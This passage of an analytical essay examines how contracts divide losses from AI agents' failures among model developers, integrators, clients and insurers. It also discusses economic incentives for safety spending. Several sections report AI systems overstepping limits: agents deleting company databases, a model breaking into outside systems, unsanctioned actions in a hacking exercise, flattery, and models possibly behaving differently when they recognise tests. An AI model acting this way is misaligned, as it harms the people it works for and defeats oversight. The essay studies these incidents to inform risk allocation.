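To get past Anthropic's cap, an integrator would therefore have to show that the developer broke a duty that exists apart from the contract, which is hard when the only loss is money. The same law could also defeat the caps in the integrator's own client contracts if a court found that the integrator was grossly negligent in letting an agent pay new accounts all weekend with nobody watching.

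### A clause for misdirected funds

Now suppose the integrator had negotiated a contract in which the developer covers client funds that the agent misdirects, up to three times annual fees, without proof of a breach. The limit is $1.2 million, but the clause reimburses only what the integrator owes its clients, so the developer pays $900,000. The insurer pays nothing, and the integrator still bears its $2 million in lost profit.

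| Who bears the $3.8 million | Standard terms, no breach proved | Standard terms, breach proved | Negotiated clause | Negotiated clause and higher client caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $0 | $400,000 | $900,000 | $1.2 million |
| Clients | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 | $600,000 |
| Insurer | $850,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Integrator | $2.05 million | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |

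The integrator gains only $50,000 from the clause, while its insurer gains $850,000. The clients gain nothing, because their contracts haven't changed. The clause is still useful to the integrator if its insurer refuses to pay, and may help the integrator get a lower premium.

The integrator can also use the clause to improve its product by offering clients higher caps. In the last column, it has raised each client's cap from $30,000 to $40,000, or $1.2 million in total, to match the developer's promise. This reduces the clients' share by $300,000 at no cost to the integrator.

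### If the agent injures someone

Suppose the integrator also sells an agent that runs buildings, under the same contracts, and that agent closes a car-park gate on a courier. The courier's injuries come to $1.8 million, and the integrator again loses $2 million in profit when clients leave.

| | Misdirected money | Injury, United States | Injury, European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the victim sue the developer? | Usually not with success | Yes, if the developer was careless or sold a defective product | Yes, if a defect in the model made the agent defective |
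| Do the contracts' caps limit the victim? | Yes, against the integrator | No | No |
| Can the victim collect everything from one firm? | No | In some states | Yes, from the integrator or a liable developer |
| Does the misdirected-funds clause help? | Yes | No | No |
| Who bears the integrator's lost profit? | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator |

In an American state where each defendant owes only its own share, if fault were split 50-30-20 as in the flood, the integrator would owe $900,000, the developer $540,000 and the client $360,000. Under an indemnity like OpenAI's, the developer could pass its $540,000 back to the integrator, which would then owe $1.44 million. If the integrator had a $1 million insurance policy that covered both injuries and indemnities, it would have to pay the remaining $440,000 itself. Under Anthropic's narrower indemnity, the developer might have to pay its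 own $540,000.

In the EU, the courier could collect the full amount from either firm if the revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to the agent. The tenant with the broken wrist could do the same. Subject to national law, an integrator that paid might recover at most $400,000 from the developer, while a developer that paid could seek the whole $1.8 million from the integrator under an indemnity like OpenAI's.

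The negotiated clause doesn't help with the injury because it covers only one kind of failure. An integrator that sells several kinds of agent needs to consider the worst harm each can cause before deciding what to negotiate for.

### Higher caps and a wider meaning of direct loss

Common Paper publishes free standard contracts and can see which terms firms change. Its report draws on 16,140 signed agreements, some of them confidentiality agreements. In the year to June 2026, 96% of the software contracts capped liability at one times the fees, and 6.9% had a higher cap for named claims, known as a supercap, up from 4.1% a year earlier. Supercaps of twice the fees were more common than those of five times. The share of contracts with unlimited liability for some claims rose from 1.1% to 10.2%, but mostly for extreme conduct such as fraud.

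Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) found supercaps, or secondary liability caps, in over 32% of negotiated agreements but only about 6% of vendors' own forms. In both groups they mainly cover failures such as data breaches, so a supercap for an agent's payment errors would be unusual. The National Law Review suggests supercaps for harm to third parties as a compromise between unlimited liability and a cap that is too low.

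The integrator can argue for a higher cap because its fees bear no relation to how much money the agent can move. The developer has two good answers. Honigman explains that vendors hold to low caps partly because they can't insure the risk. And if a developer gave 1,000 integrators the clause in the example, one faulty update could cost it $1.2 billion in a week.

A supercap of any size is worth little if the developer can treat what the integrator owes its clients as an indirect loss, which the contract excludes. Honigman therefore advises customers to exempt third-party claims over AI outputs from the exclusion of consequential damages. For a payments agent, it would be enough for the contract to say that direct loss includes money the agent sends to the wrong account and anything the integrator must pay clients because of it. In return, the developer can reasonably ask for a daily limit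 on what the agent pays out, since it can't price a risk of unknown size.

### Indemnities and warranties

The Malaysian law firm HHQ proposes that suppliers indemnify a client only when an agent acts outside its instructions or assigned protocols. Suppliers resist broader promises because an agent's behaviour often depends on what the client tells it to do. That objection is much weaker when the agent breaks a limit that both firms agreed on.

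Such an indemnity depends on how precisely the contract describes the agent's permissions. If the agent may "pay suppliers' invoices", the agent's supplier can argue that a payment to the wrong account was a permitted act done badly. If the agent may pay only accounts on an approved list, the same payment is clearly outside its permissions. In an example from HHQ, a shopper returning a broken washing machine mistypes one digit of the order number, and the retailer's agent cancels a stranger's order. The agent was allowed to cancel orders, so the indemnity might not apply. Bristows' *Contracting for agentic AI and AI procurement* advises firms to settle in advance who is responsible when an agent stays within its technical permissions but does something the customer never intended.

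An integrator can offer this indemnity more easily than a developer because the integrator sets the permissions. A developer will argue that the approved list belongs in the integrator's software, where no model could override it. That argument is strong for payments but weaker for an agent whose limits are hard to write as rules, such as one that negotiates prices by email.

Warranties are also scarce. Using data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, Mack found in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* that only 17% of AI vendors' contracts promised that the product would match its documentation, against 42% for subscription software generally. Vendors argue that they can't guarantee a system whose answers vary. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) suggests that the firms agree on a set of test cases and a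 pass rate, since one successful run proves little. The bill-paying agent might have to send 9,998 of 10,000 test payments to the right account. The client can then measure the agent against that rate, but by agreeing to it, the client also accepts a certain number of errors.

Suppliers may be more willing to promise precautions than results. In *Agentic AI contracts*, written after an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers expects vendors to refuse blanket liability for how an agent carries out its tasks, but thinks they may accept liability for failing to monitor and test the agent regularly or to keep recent backups. For the bill-paying agent, the integrator could promise that a second program would check every new account number. If the integrator then skipped the check, the clients could prove a breach without explaining why the model chose the wrong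 accounts.

### Logs and model changes

A client that can't see what the agent did will struggle to use any of these promises. Mayer Brown recommends a right to the agent's logs, instructions, tool-use records and model version. The contract should also set the format of these records and how long the supplier keeps them, including for a reasonable time after the contract ends. To protect trade secrets, the firms can agree that only an independent expert will read the instructions after an incident.

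Privacy terms can defeat this right. Two lawyers describe a "zero data retention" option in *Contracting around AI*, which the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published around late 2024. Under this option, the developer doesn't store requests or responses in its logs. A bank may choose it to protect its customers, but after a payment error, only the integrator would have a copy of what the model received and returned, if it had kept one.

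Lander & Rogers advises clients to ask for advance written notice of updates, a right to refuse some changes, and a duty to reverse any change the client didn't approve. An integrator can promise this for its own software, but for a hosted model it needs the same promise from the developer. A developer with thousands of customers can't let each one veto an update, especially one that fixes a security flaw. It is more realistic to ask the developer to keep the old version running for a fixed period while the integrator repeats its tests.

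### Matching the terms up and down the chain

An integrator has to cover the difference when it promises its clients more than the developer has promised it. Suppose the 30 clients negotiate liability caps of twice their fees, while the developer's standard terms stay the same. The clients now recover all $1.8 million. The insurer pays its limit of $1 million, and the integrator bears the other $800,000 plus its lost profit, for a total of $2.8 million. That is $750,000 more than before, and the developer still pays nothing.

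Even when the caps match, an integrator may have to pay more than the cap in its client's contract. A client that has recovered only half its money from the integrator might sue the developer for the rest. The client would probably lose, but if it won, an indemnity like OpenAI's could make the integrator pay that half too. Both developers extend their own limits on liability to the firms that license technology to them. An integrator can do something similar by stating in its client contracts that one cap covers claims against it and its suppliers together.

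Large companies sometimes avoid the problem by contracting with the developer themselves and hiring an integrator only to build the agent. Mayer Brown assumes this structure and says it suits many companies' privacy and security rules. The client then has its own claim against the developer, subject to the developer's liability cap, and the integrator is liable only for its own work.

In either structure, Mayer Brown suggests giving more of the risk to whichever firm could make the relevant decision. For example, a client that insists on a model the integrator advised against should bear more of the consequences. Morgan Lewis similarly separates producing the work from using it in *AI Deliverables and Liability*. It would hold a vendor responsible for testing what it delivers, but not make the vendor "an insurer of decisions it cannot control". The principle is sensible but doesn't settle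 this example, because the developer controlled the model, the integrator controlled the payment software, and the clients could have asked for a person to approve new accounts. Mayer Brown admits that many failures have causes that no single firm fully controls.

### What firms obtain

Lawyers who negotiate these contracts report that terms are slowly shifting in customers' favor, mostly in large deals. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (Shelkey, 2026) reports that more contracts set accuracy thresholds and require vendors to fix poor results, at least where AI performs critical tasks. Vendors still resist some requests for audit rights and for liability tied to outcomes. Morgan Lewis, where Shelkey leads the contracts practice, says that the market hasn't settled and that broad disclaimers remain common for standard AI products. Clifford Chance thinks a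 customer may get higher liability caps and wider indemnities for a high-value or custom-built agent, but perhaps not for an off-the-shelf one.

The clause in the example is optimistic, because none of these lawyers describes a model developer agreeing to cover misdirected client funds. The lawyers in IAPP's article wrote that developers reserved negotiated deals for "just the largest customers". Other firms could choose more expensive enterprise versions, some of which had higher caps.

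Small integrators are in a weak position to negotiate, partly because negotiation has a fixed cost. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the threefold clause costs the developer its full amount. The expected cost is then $12,000 a year for the integrator that pays $400,000 in fees and $600 for one that pays $20,000, or 3% of fees in both cases. But if the developer's lawyers need $10,000 of time to agree special wording, that is 2.5% of the larger customer's annual fees and half of the smaller one's. A developer could reasonably refuse to negotiate with the smaller customer even if that customer's agent were safer.

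Lander & Rogers says that clients often have more bargaining power over small firms that build or customise AI tools, and that these firms are unlikely to be able to pass their clients' demands on to the large providers they depend on. A small integrator may therefore have to accept the doubled caps that cost it an extra $750,000 in the example, or risk losing the client.

It can still reduce the possible loss. Clifford Chance recommends configuring agents so they can't take high-impact or irreversible actions on their own. If the integrator's software had required a person's approval once a client's payments to new accounts reached $30,000, the agent could have misdirected at most $900,000. The original caps would have covered all of it, and the insurer would have paid everything except the $50,000 deductible.

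## Whether early integrators act as unpaid safety testers

An integrator that can't negotiate accepts the developer's standard terms, builds an agent on the model and pays for most of what goes wrong. If the model has a fault that nobody has noticed yet, the integrator may discover it by flooding a shop. That sounds like unpaid safety testing, but the description fits only if four conditions hold:

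- Exposure: integrators use a model before its failures are well known.
- Loss: they bear the losses that those failures cause.
- Information: what they learn reaches the developer.
- No payment: the developer gives them nothing in return.

Buyers of any new product can meet the conditions on exposure and loss. Someone whose new car breaks down hasn't tested it for the manufacturer unless the manufacturer learns the cause.

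### What testing before release can miss

Developers test their models before release and let outsiders test some of them. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities, reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026). It had given the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks weren't hard enough to establish one. METR did see the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions. An integrator could learn from this that instructions sometimes fail, but not whether "keep every flat above eight degrees" would fail once in ten runs or once in a million.

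METR (2026) also had little time to test the next version, Mythos 5.1. It had access to the model for ten business days, along with Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. The heating agent, by contrast, runs every day of the year in a building that no benchmark covers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two limits that more testing time would not remove. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, in which case they may behave differently in real use. Some harmful behaviour may also appear only in particular contexts, where it is harder to find. Anthropic was writing about catastrophic harm, but the second limit also matters for lesser harms, since integrators use models in thousands of particular contexts, such as a property manager's inbox during a cold January.

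In METR's external review of that report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The review says little directly about floods, but developers look hardest for catastrophic faults, so they are unlikely to be better at finding the ordinary ones that hurt integrators.

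Developers rely on real use to find some of what testing misses. In a 2023 post on its approach to safety, OpenAI wrote that it could not predict every use or abuse of its technology in the lab, so it released new systems gradually to a widening group of people and learned as it went. Real use of one model also serves as evidence about the next. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), much of Anthropic's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 came from its similarity to earlier models, which many people had used without signs of intentional misbehaviour. In a May review of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, METR (2026) likewise relied partly on evidence gathered after release.

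Gradual release is sensible because it avoids exposing everyone at once, but an absence of bad signs is good evidence only if the developer would have noticed them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 got into an outside company's systems during a test in January 2026, and that Anthropic found out only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant set. It then searched roughly 481 million and found no other case as serious. Those records came largely from Anthropic's own testing and training, and a failure on a customer's servers would be even harder to notice.

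Integrators do have some warning, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's break-ins partly to two tendencies that the company had already described in system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. One is a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data to get past a login problem showed the same tendency. An integrator who reads system cards carefully knows what kind of accident to expect, but not when it will happen or what it will cost.

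Waiting for other firms to find a model's faults doesn't work very well either. METR's reports on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 came out twelve weeks apart. An integrator that waited three months for its rivals to find the first model's faults would be ready to adopt it just as the next model arrived. Some of what the rivals learned would still apply, because similar models tend to have similar faults, but an integrator that keeps up with new models always adopts them fairly early.

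### Faults that users found first

Users have sometimes caught faults that the developer's tests missed. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It later said that its formal tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

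The second case also involved business customers. In August and September 2025, users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three faults in how it ran its models, one of which affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Anthropic admitted that its tests had not detected the decline. Its privacy rules had also slowed the investigation, because engineers could not freely read the conversations that had gone wrong.

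In both cases, a great many people complained publicly. Even so, Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the reports about Claude from normal variation in feedback, and the three faults together produced a confusing mix of symptoms. An agent that freezes one pipe in one building produces one complaint, which would most obviously go to the integrator. After an agent deleted SaaStr's database, Replit changed its own product, but no resulting change to Anthropic's models is publicly known.

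Professional testers produce more useful safety evidence than integrators do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, set for Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Ordinary customers should expect a much lower rate, because the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. The institute ran the exercise many times and published its findings, which gave Anthropic a set of transcripts to investigate. An integrator usually has only a partial log of a single accident, and legal advice not to discuss it.

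### The terms for beta services

OpenAI comes closest to recruiting customers as testers in its terms for beta services, which include alpha, preview and early-access features. It offers them "to allow testing and evaluation", excludes them from its indemnities and does not promise to keep the customer's content secure or undamaged. Its May 2025 agreement also states that OpenAI may change a beta service without notice, has not put it through the same auditing as finished services, and accepts no liability for it.

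The beta label makes little practical difference in the flood case, because the integrator would probably recover nothing even if the service were finished. It matters more when the photographer sues over a generated picture, because the label removes the one indemnity that might have helped the integrator.

The integrator's own promises, by contrast, have no exception for beta services. If the shopkeeper sues OpenAI over an agent built on a preview feature, the May 2025 terms still require the integrator to defend OpenAI, so the integrator can end up paying OpenAI's legal costs.

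Such wording is much older than AI agents. A contract in Law Insider's clause library, apparently written for software sold to a school district, also disclaims all liability for beta services and says they are not for production use. Anthropic also calls its beta services "not suitable for production use" in a January 2025 copy of its terms for customers on Amazon's Bedrock platform.

That is fair advice, and an integrator can follow it by running the preview model on a copy of its system, with invented tenants and simulated boilers, where a mistake would only show up in a log. An integrator that connects the same model to real heating has ignored a plain warning. The advice is harder to follow when the features that agents need stay in preview for a long time, because rivals may sell those features to clients anyway.

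### What reaches the developer

Suppose the integrator tells the developer that the model keeps ignoring its heating instruction. OpenAI may use that feedback "without restriction or compensation", and Anthropic may use it "without obligation to Customer". But the integrator doesn't have to report the problem. Anthropic's terms require customers to report that someone has compromised or attacked their account, but not that the model did something dangerous.

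The developer can't freely use its customers' data to find failures itself. OpenAI's May 2025 terms bar it from using a business customer's content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. Anthropic's terms forbid training models on customer content and treat it as confidential, so Anthropic may use it only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. Even if the developer still holds a copy of what the model received and returned on the night of the flood, it may not use that log to improve the model.

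Customers have good reasons to want these limits, because an agent's logs can contain private information. But the limits also mean that developers learn least from the agents with the most access.

The developer's right to use the log is less clear when an integrator attaches it to a complaint, because the log is then part of the feedback, which the developer may use freely, but is still customer content. An integrator that wants the fault fixed should remove the tenants' details and state in writing what the developer may do with the rest.

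Abuse monitoring fills some of the gap. OpenAI may use customer content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and Anthropic can require customers to answer reasonable questions about how they use its models. This helps when an agent starts breaking into other companies' computers, because the requests look suspicious. It helps much less when an agent wrongly turns off a boiler, because a request to turn off the heating in flat 12 looks the same in July, when it saves gas, as it does in a frost. The developer doesn't know the temperature outside and never hears that the pipe burst.

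Incident reporting laws add little for an accident of this size. Under the EU's AI Act, once the delayed rules for high-risk systems apply, a business that uses such a system will have to report a serious incident to the system's provider, and the provider will have to tell the authorities. The provider is usually the integrator, so the model's developer hears about the incident only if somebody passes the report on. An agent that controls the heating in a few flats probably isn't high-risk, in which case these rules wouldn't cover it.

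Public complaints reach developers faster. Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion named the model, the coding tool and the cloud provider, and anyone at Anthropic could read it. But a developer that relies on angry posts hears mainly about failures that victims are willing to embarrass themselves by making public.

### What early users get in return

Neither developer's standard terms offer payment for finding a fault or a lower price for using an unfinished feature. The discounts in the May 2025 agreement depend on how much the customer has committed to buy. Any reward for early use therefore has to come from a separate programme or a private deal.

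Some programmes do compensate firms for information. In 2025 OpenAI gave certain customers free daily usage if they let it train on their inputs and outputs. For firms that joined, this partly answers the complaint that they are unpaid testers. But the reward depended on how much the customer used, so a firm received nothing extra if its logs revealed a dangerous fault.

Early access can be valuable too. Anthropic's Glasswing programme gives selected organisations its strongest models to find security flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits at the programme's launch in April 2026. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). These organisations are well rewarded, but they mostly use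 the model to test their own software. An integrator that gets a new model on release day receives neither early access nor the credits.

Large customers may get help from the developer's engineers, but small integrators rarely do. This help can prevent accidents, so it is worth more than a discount to a firm with a dangerous product.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, mostly don't cover the kind of flaw integrators find. When OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023, it paid for security holes and excluded problems with what the model said. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method of getting past its safeguards on a wide range of dangerous topics. If a model ignores a heating instruction in 30 runs out of 200, that failure is not a security hole, and nobody attacked the model to cause it. Documenting those runs is useful, but neither program was designed to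 pay an integrator for it.

None of these rewards rises with the integrator's risk. The heating integrator would need about $3,000 a year to cover its expected loss from floods, while a firm whose agent sorts emails would need almost nothing. If rewards depend on volume, the email firm could easily receive the larger reward.

Working without pay can help a tester stay independent, since a paid tester has a reason to please the developer. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement and said so in a note on its independence. Unlike METR, though, an integrator might have to compensate anyone the model later harms.

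### Who chose the risk

The best reply on the developers' behalf is that early integrators take the risk knowingly. The integrator that first offers a reliable heating agent may win clients who stay for years. It could have kept the older model or required a person's approval for every boiler, but it chose to move faster. Because it keeps any profit from starting early, it has a weak claim to have someone else cover the losses.

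That is persuasive when the integrator understood the risk, but even the developers find it hard to describe. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its agents could expose it to large and hard-to-predict claims. Anthropic pointed to agents that keep deep access to customers' systems and run for days, and warned that its liability caps might not be "enforceable or adequate". If Anthropic can't predict the claims with all its test results, a two-person company that read the system card can't have weighed them properly. The small company may still have knowingly accepted the uncertainty, as small companies do in many other matters.

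The reply doesn't work for people further down the chain. The property manager may not know that the integrator switched models last week. The shopkeeper gets no share of the commercial lead and had no chance to refuse. Free Press Journal reports that US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson asked in September whether an innocent user should be responsible for an unforeseen result. That is a fair question about the property manager, and the shopkeeper has an even stronger claim to protection because they didn't use the agent.

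An integrator can partly answer this objection by telling clients when it uses a beta service, letting them stay on an older model and carrying insurance that covers the flood. Those steps cost money, which rightly reduces the advantage of being early.

### Waiting and keeping quiet

One integrator's bad experience is useful to other integrators. If the heating integrator discovers that the model turns off boilers and reports it, every rival can add a frost rule the same day. Economists call a benefit like this an externality, because the firm that produces it can't charge for it.

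In a hypothetical example, 50 integrators are deciding whether to adopt a new model. The model has an 80% chance of being sound, which would earn each user an extra $40,000, and a 20% chance of having a hidden fault, which would cost each user $200,000 within a year. An integrator that goes first loses $8,000 on average, because its expected gain is $32,000 and its expected loss is $40,000. If everyone can see what happened to it, the other 49 adopt the model only if it is sound, and each gains $32,000 on average. The group would gain almost $1.6 million on average if one firm went first, but no single firm wants to.

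Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris analysed this problem in their 1999 paper *Strategic Experimentation*. They found that when parties can watch each other's experiments, they experiment too little as a group, because each hopes somebody else will go first. But they also found that a party may experiment more if good results will encourage others to try, since it can then learn from them.

In a 1995 study, Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig found evidence of the same thing among Indian farmers adopting high-yield seeds during the Green Revolution. Farmers earned more from the seeds when their neighbours had experience with them, but did not fully count their neighbours' gains when deciding what to plant. An important difference is that other firms can't see an integrator's agent the way farmers can see a neighbour's field.

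In the example, the commercial lead can be reason enough for an integrator to go first. If being early is worth another $30,000 when the model is sound, the average loss of $8,000 becomes an average gain of $16,000. A $10,000 credit from the developer would also be enough, and the developer has good reason to offer it because a successful first user could bring in 49 more customers. On this view, a reward for early users is an ordinary commercial expense, and the developer can stop paying it once enough firms are willing to go first for the lead alone.

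The benefit to other firms disappears if the integrator hides what happened. It has reasons to, since clients may leave, the shopkeeper's lawyers may quote the announcement, and rivals would learn from the failure without suffering it. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also forbids either side from making public statements about their relationship without the other's written permission. It is debatable whether that covers a post about a model that froze a pipe, but a small firm's lawyer might well advise against publishing one. Anthropic's terms don't place an equivalent ban on customers.

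When early integrators don't report faults, later firms have worse information than they think. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being faulty, and only a quarter of integrators that suffer the fault would report it. If the first integrator reports nothing, the chance that the model is faulty falls only to about 16%. The second integrator may accept that risk, which leaves it with roughly a one-in-six chance of repeating an accident that has already happened.

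A private report to the developer avoids most of these difficulties. The developer can retrain a hosted model or warn every customer at once, and the first integrator avoids public embarrassment. The integrator also benefits, because it wants a model that follows instructions. But it has to trust the developer to act, since the report doesn't oblige the developer to fix the problem or tell anyone else.

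### A verdict on each condition

| Condition | Beta services | Finished services |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Met. OpenAI offers them for testing | Partly met. Developers publish the kinds of fault, but not how often each will occur in a particular product |
| Loss | Met under OpenAI's terms, apart from what clients, outsiders and insurers bear | Mostly met, with the same exceptions and a small chance of recovering something |
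| Information | Partly met. Beta users may send feedback, but don't have to | Weakly met. Content stays off-limits for training unless the customer agrees otherwise, and many failures look normal to the developer |
| No payment | Mostly met. Early access is the usual reward | Mostly met. Credits and discounts exist, but don't depend on the risk |

An integrator that runs a beta service in a live agent and tells the developer what went wrong can therefore fairly be called an "unpaid safety tester". The term fits most integrators on finished services less well, because the developer often learns nothing from their losses. The integrator still pays for the flood, but this is arguably worse for safety than unpaid testing because the model goes on turning off boilers in other people's buildings.

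## How the split affects developers' spending on safety

A developer that learns of a fault in its model can often reduce it for all its customers with a single fix. The developer pays for the fix, but under the standard terms most of the savings go to integrators, clients, insurers and people like the shopkeeper. Whether the developer makes the fix depends largely on how much of those savings it can recover through its prices.

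### What each firm has reason to spend

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example of an accident that would cost its victim 100 and that only one party can prevent.

| | No care | Moderate care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the care costs | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Chance of an accident | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Average loss from accidents | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Care and losses together | 15 | 13 | 14 |

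Moderate care is best for society because it has the lowest total cost of care and accident losses. High care prevents more accidents, but it costs 3 more than moderate care and reduces losses by only 2. A party that pays for every accident bears the total cost and so chooses moderate care, while a party that never pays for accidents bears only the cost of care and so takes none.

The integrator and the developer can usually both help prevent an agent's accidents. The integrator can add a frost rule, and the developer can train the model to follow instructions more reliably. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that if an injurer always pays in full, a victim who could also have taken care has no reason to. The same reasoning applies to a developer whose customers always pay. Negligence rules can give both sides a reason to take care if courts know how much care to expect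 from each. Under the standard contracts, however, the integrator normally bears the loss regardless of how much care the developer took, unless the developer was grossly negligent.

Under negligence law, a court can ask whether a developer tested its model before release, but it can hardly decide whether the developer should have spent two years looking for a better training method. Shavell mentions research and development as hard to include in a standard of care. A developer that meets the standard owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so negligence liability gives it no reason to fund research that might prevent them. Strict liability does give it a reason, but in Europe only for the kinds of harm that the product liability directive covers.

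A developer's incentive to spend on safety also depends on how many victims obtain compensation from it. If only one in ten does, the developer can expect to pay for a tenth of the harm, so it has correspondingly less reason to spend on safety.

### How prices could correct the problem

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that who is liable may not affect how much harm occurs. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm, and a third steer would destroy $3 of crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping that steer costs $3 in damages. If the rancher isn't liable, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the steer removed, so keeping it means giving up $3. In both cases the rancher keeps the steer only if it brings in more than $3, so liability changes how much money each of them has but not the number of cattle.

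An integrator that expects to lose $100,000 because of a fault should pay up to $100,000 more for a model without it, so a developer that leaves the fault in place gives up that money. Shavell argues more generally that if customers know the risks of products perfectly, they pay less for risky ones, and manufacturers take the right amount of care even without liability.

This result depends on two demanding conditions, which *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) gives as rational parties and no transaction costs. Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". The parties have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it, and these steps can cost more than the bargain is worth.

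For agents, the integrator would have to know how often each model ignores instructions, which even the developer may not know for a particular use. The people who suffer the loss also have to take part in the bargain, directly or through someone else. The shopkeeper will never negotiate with a model developer, but if the law makes the integrator pay for the stock, the integrator has a reason to demand a safer model on the shopkeeper's behalf. If nobody is liable for the café's lost customers, nobody has a reason to demand a safer model to prevent that loss. The same is true of clients' losses above the integrator's liability cap, unless clients pay integrators more for safer agents.

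### A fix that 200 integrators need

Suppose a fix to the model would cost the developer $10 million and save each of 200 integrators $100,000, or $20 million in total. The fix is worth making, but an integrator that funded it alone would spend $10 million to save $100,000. If all 200 contributed $50,000 each, they would cover the cost and each come out $50,000 ahead. However, a fix to a hosted model reaches every customer, so each integrator would do better still by letting the others pay.

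The developer can avoid this problem by making the fix and raising its prices. If it can charge each integrator an extra $60,000, it collects $12 million and makes $2 million, and each integrator still gains $40,000. If it can charge only $40,000, it would collect $8 million and lose $2 million, so it leaves the fault in place. The developer profits from the fix only if it can charge integrators more than half of what they gain from it.

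It can fall below half if integrators doubt that the fault is gone or can switch to a cheaper rival. Insurance also reduces what they will pay. If an insurer covers $60,000 of each integrator's expected $100,000 loss and doesn't lower premiums for safer models, the fix is worth only $40,000 to each integrator, and the developer would lose money even if it collected that full amount.

The capped liability in the standard terms would hardly change the calculation. Suppose each integrator's expected loss of $100,000 comes from a one-in-three chance of losing $300,000, and each contract caps the developer's liability at $20,000. Even if every affected integrator won its claim, the developer would expect to pay about $1.3 million in total, far less than the cost of the fix.

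A fix by the developer is not always worth the money. If a $1,000 frost rule prevented the floods just as well, all 200 integrators could add one for a total of $200,000, and the developer's $10 million fix would be a waste. Whether the developer should fix a fault depends on the losses that would remain after integrators had taken sensible precautions.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

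Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a game between one developer and one integrator. The developer moves first and brings the technology to a safety level b0. The integrator then raises it to a final level b1. A safer product earns more, and the firms share the revenue. Their payoffs are:

- Developer: d·r·b1 − c0·b0²
- Integrator: (1−d)·r·b1 − c1·(b1−b0)²

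Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, d is the developer's share of that revenue, and c0 and c1 set how expensive safety is for each firm. Costs rise with the square of the improvement, so each further step costs more than the one before.

If r = 4, d = 0.5 and c0 = c1 = 1, each firm earns 2 for every unit of final safety. The integrator improves the product until further improvement would cost it more than 2 per unit, which happens after one unit. The developer also stops after one unit, so b0 is 1 and b1 is 2. Each firm earns 4, spends 1 and keeps 3.

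A single company that did both jobs would keep all the revenue from its improvements. It would add two units at each stage, reach a safety level of 4 and earn 8, compared with the 6 that the two firms earn together. Sharing the revenue therefore gives both firms less reason to spend, even before any regulator or court is involved.

Now suppose a regulator requires the integrator's finished product to reach a safety level of at least 1.9, slightly below its current level, and requires nothing of the developer. The developer can now spend nothing. The integrator must reach 1.9 by itself or leave the market, and it stays because its revenue of 3.8 just exceeds its costs of 3.61. The developer's profit rises from 3 to 3.8, the integrator's falls from 3 to 0.19, and the product becomes less safe.

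Without the rule, this strategy would have failed. If the developer had spent nothing, the integrator would have stopped at a safety level of 1, and the developer would have earned only 2.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's level (b0) | Final level (b1) | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.9 for the integrator only | 0 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
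| 1 for the developer, 2.2 for the integrator | 1 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.96 |
| 1.1 for the developer, 2.2 for the integrator | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

With these numbers, a minimum that applies only to the integrator backfires if it is between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. Above 2, the final product gets safer, but the integrator does most of the safety work.

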